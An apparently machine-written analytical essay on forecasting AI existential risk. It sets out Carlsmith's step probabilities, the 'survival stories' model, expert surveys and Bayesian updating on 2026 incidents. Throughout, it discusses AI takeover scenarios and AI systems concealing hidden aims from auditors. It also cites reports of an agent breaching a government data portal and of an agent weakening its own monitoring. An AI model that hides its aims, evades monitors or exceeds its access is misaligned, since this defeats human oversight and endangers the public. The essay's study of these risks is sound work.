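| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at an advanced level, at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
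| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These figures multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising each of the first five figures by 15 percent of its value, so that 40 percent becomes 46, is enough to double the total, and nobody could prove that 40 is more accurate than 46.

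Carlsmith's steps say nothing about speed. AI systems that took power over thirty years would count as much as ones that took it overnight.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead what could save humanity. They find four possibilities, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a *technical plateau*), or people might ban the research (a *cultural plateau*). If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity (*alignment*), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems (*oversight*).

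The table shows the chance that several imaginary people give to each possibility, assuming that the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
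| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent would need to be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would succeed to put the risk below 5 percent.

This total can't be used as the probability of sudden collapse, because it covers a few thousand years and includes near-extinction and loss of autonomy as well as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also deliberately leave aside how the destruction happens, whether by a virus, weapons or gradual economic disempowerment.

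Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows that the moderate optimist's risk estimate rises when the steps are connected. Many methods of oversight would use trustworthy AI to watch other AI, so they fail if alignment fails. If half the chance of successful oversight depends on these methods, that chance falls from 50 to 25 percent once alignment has failed, and the estimated risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. Allowing for a similar link with the cultural plateau raises it to 10.4 percent.

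Unknown ways to survive lower the figure. One more with a 50 percent chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent, and four would cut it to 0.4 percent. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on the total. Replying to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. The host may not have thought of every excuse, but the obvious ones, such as illness or a missing babysitter, cover most cases.

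### When the list of pathways is too short

Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau would not end the danger. Accumulative risk comes from many ordinary AI systems, so it could continue even if no AI became extremely powerful. Suppose the moderate optimist gives accumulative collapse a 10 percent chance in a world with a technical plateau. Such a world is 50 percent likely, so this adds 5 percentage points and brings the total to 11.25 percent, without any change in the optimist's view of superintelligence.

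Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years would count as extremely powerful by their definition, so this case would not be a technical plateau. This keeps the formula valid but changes what the first row means. A person who gave that row 50 percent while thinking only of superintelligence now has to lower the figure.

They also point out that speed and outcome are separate. A sudden nuclear war could leave people alive at bare subsistence in a nuclear winter, and AI systems could gather power slowly before suddenly destroying humanity. They concede that a race to build AI could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before either had built powerful AI. Their model omits this route because they wanted to study how humanity might survive AI, but a forecast of sudden collapse has to include it.

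Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), gives another example of how a short list misleads people. Many people dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue AI implausible. Nielsen worries more about what people could do with the knowledge a superintelligence would provide. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse. Its attacks killed dozens, though police found that it had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. With better scientific advice, a group like that might do far more damage, even if the AI advising it had no goals of its own.

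### What the surveys ask

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. When organizers put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard event about AI risk, the mean was 50.5 percent. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, so the gap mostly reflects who answered.

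*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20 percent chance that AI turns out "catastrophic", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes badly wrong for civilization. Neither outcome has to mean extinction.

None of these questions is about how fast the catastrophe would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer. Between May and June 2026 it asked a panel of AI experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts answered for a slow case, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid case, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

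| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The five-year limit excludes a decline that kills people over decades and disempowerment without mass death. It still groups a week-long plague with a four-year nuclear famine. The survey also counts disasters from which humanity would recover, so the 10 percent is not an estimate of existential risk. Experts think fast progress makes a disaster about five times as likely, which is the survey's clearest finding for the present question. Both optimists and pessimists wrote in their comments that speed leaves less time to adapt.

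In an earlier round of the same survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when human-level AI would arrive, which is yet another question.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from the AI Futures Project, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from an 18-month takeoff at full speed. The group thinks the chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. These figures assume a fast takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable with the researchers' 5 percent, which had to allow for AI never getting that far.

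*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses such a figure as the starting point for a model. A common rule that slowed every developer would lower the chance of catastrophe, compared with a race, by 69 percentage points if the starting figure is 75 percent and by 21 points if it is 25 percent. The rule helps in both cases, but the estimated size of the benefit depends largely on that starting figure, which is a guess.

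Narayanan and Kapoor consider all such probabilities too unreliable to guide governments. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that forecasters have no comparable past events to count. They cannot use animal extinctions or industrial accidents to estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

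A range at least shows how much the forecaster doesn't know. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die with one star, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Even if a forecaster gave each of the five steps a fairly narrow range of 40 to 60 percent, the probability of all five would be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent. Estimates this loose can show which step two people disagree about, but they are too imprecise to support a law that applies at 5 percent but not at 4.

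### Where the arguments divide

*Why They Disagree*, revised in September 2026, tried to find those points of disagreement on a large scale, using the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument about AI into a conclusion and its premises, including unspoken ones, and a third model reconciled the results. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

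The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in 9,182 pairs and classified 7,526 of the pairs as contradictory. For each contradiction, they looked for the root, a disagreement that did not depend on any other. On average, about 40 percent of the roots were about cause and effect, 26 percent were forecasts, and 11 percent were about values. Only 19 percent were about present facts, although facts made up 39 percent of the premises.

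Takeoff speed was one of the main disagreements. The study found 21 optimistic and 35 pessimistic arguments about how quickly decisive ability could emerge. Ten guests made the most common optimistic argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. The study also compared separate interviews with LeCun and Yampolskiy. Four of the disagreements it found between them would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

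These counts describe what podcast guests said, and a popular argument may be wrong. All the interviews took place before METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration, so some of the ten might now argue differently. But if most of the dispute is about forecasts and causes, evidence could in principle reduce it.

### How to weigh a year of incidents

Suppose a year passes in which AI systems misbehave several times, and people find and stop each failure before it does serious harm. A forecaster thinks such a year is 80 percent likely if AI catastrophe would be gradual and 40 percent likely if it would be sudden. The rule for updating is:

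new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if gradual ÷ chance of the evidence if sudden)

If the odds were even before, they are now 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or two to one in favour of the gradual view, a probability of 67 percent. This calculation assumes that only one of the two views can be right, so the forecaster might call a catastrophe "sudden" if most of the damage happens within a year.

The same figures also determine in advance how the forecaster should respond to any other kind of year. Such a year must be 20 percent likely on the gradual view and 60 percent likely on the sudden one, so it should triple the odds in favour of the sudden view. A forecaster who would count a quiet year as further support for the gradual view is not weighing evidence.

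A second year of contained incidents may shift the odds less than the first, which doubled them, because after one such year both sides would expect another. If the probability of another is now 90 percent under the gradual view and 80 percent under the sudden view, the odds in favor of the gradual view rise only from 2 to 2.25.

A shift towards the gradual view does not make AI safer, either. It changes what kind of catastrophe to expect, if there is one.

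### Two readings of 2026

Most of the 19 cases of agent misbehaviour that OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

On one reading, these are the warnings to expect if the gradual view is right. The failures were small, people found them, and a company published them. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AI that people can safely study and AI that is past the point of no return. Without such a break, engineers can apply what they learn from each failure to the next model. Governments can also react quickly. On 12 June the United States suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced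 models. Two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had closed its survey, in which experts gave even odds that a major government would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order does not count toward that forecast, because the models were already out.

The other reading is that small failures reveal little about a system able to hide large ones. Suppose AI systems misbehave clumsily 20 times and skilfully 20 times, and people catch 90 percent of the clumsy cases but only 10 percent of the skilful ones. They will find 18 clumsy cases and two skilful ones, and conclude that 90 percent of the misbehaviour is clumsy when the true share is half. In Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI people can test without dying operates under different conditions from one that could kill them.

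The delays are also a poor sign. Three months passed before the Australian government heard about its own portal. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from the first superhuman programmer to superintelligence in nine months, so a three-month delay in a warning would use up a third of that time.

Outsiders may also be looking at the wrong models. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that their company's strongest models can be released safely. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A wide gap between internal and public models fits the sudden scenario, in which the decisive events happen inside a laboratory while daily life looks normal. But staff saw the trouble and talked about it, and the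 resulting report is a warning. A cautious company would also hold back dangerous models in a gradual scenario.

The two-to-one ratio seems too generous to the gradual view here. Most people who expect a sudden catastrophe would also have predicted small failures by now. Even in *AI 2027*, researchers catch signs of Agent-4's disloyalty before the takeover. If the sudden view gave a year like 2026 a 70 percent chance, against 80 percent on the gradual view, the incidents would move even odds only to 8 to 7. If the reported gap between models was 90 percent likely on the sudden view and 70 percent on the gradual one, that would move the odds the other way:

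8/7 × 7/9 = 8/9

The result is close to the forecaster's starting estimate. Others will choose different numbers, but it is hard to find honest ones with which the evidence from 2026 would settle whether a catastrophe would be abrupt or gradual. That evidence is more useful for judging the individual steps. For example, an agent that weakens its own monitoring makes hidden aims more plausible in both kinds of scenario.

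### Would people act on a warning?

Cappelen and colleagues think accidents might be the most likely way to get a ban on dangerous research, much as the accidents at Chornobyl and Fukushima set back nuclear power. Preventing a small accident could therefore make a larger one more likely. In one of their examples, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city is unharmed, the research continues, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They recommend preparing to use accidents that happen, but not causing them.

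Vredenburgh doubts that anyone could rely on this. The accident would have to be bad enough to change politics without being the catastrophe itself. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would also be using its victims as a means to an end.

Grossi adds that a ban that later failed could leave people worse off. After the nuclear accidents, research funding dried up, and countries kept running older, less safe reactors. If a warning stopped AI safety research along with other AI research, and someone then built a powerful AI anyway, the methods for controlling it would be out of date.

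Nielsen accepts that people usually deal with new technologies well by fixing problems as they appear, but notes that this works only if the problems grow slowly enough. Experts can also fail to foresee a jump. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### Evidence for each step

Evidence about each step may be easier to get than evidence about a whole catastrophe scenario, sudden or gradual. The table lists possible evidence to look for.

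| Step | Would raise its probability | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability grows | AI research keeps accelerating even when a company adds no computers | The speed-up fades as ideas get harder to find |
| Ability becomes unbeatable power | One developer pulls further ahead, and its AI beats networks with active defenders | Rivals stay within weeks of each other, and separate human approvals stop AI in realistic tests |
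| Someone starts the destruction | Investigators find AIs that behaved well in tests while hiding other aims | Auditors reliably find hidden aims that other researchers have planted |
| The damage spreads | AI gains direct control of laboratories, weapons or power grids | Drills show that health services and grid operators can contain an attack |
| Recovery fails | Robots learn to run power stations and chip factories without people | Countries test emergency food production and keep essential services running without AI |

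Tests with planted aims could give the most direct evidence about whether an AI has the hidden aims that the sudden scenario requires. One team trains a model to pursue a secret goal, and another team tries to find the goal without being told what it is. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company's new model has a hidden aim of its own, and auditors find nothing. If the auditors never raise false alarms, the chance falls to about 1 percent if they normally catch 19 out of 20 planted aims, but only to about 16 percent if they catch five. Either figure would be too low if an AI hid its own aims better than researchers could hide the planted ones.
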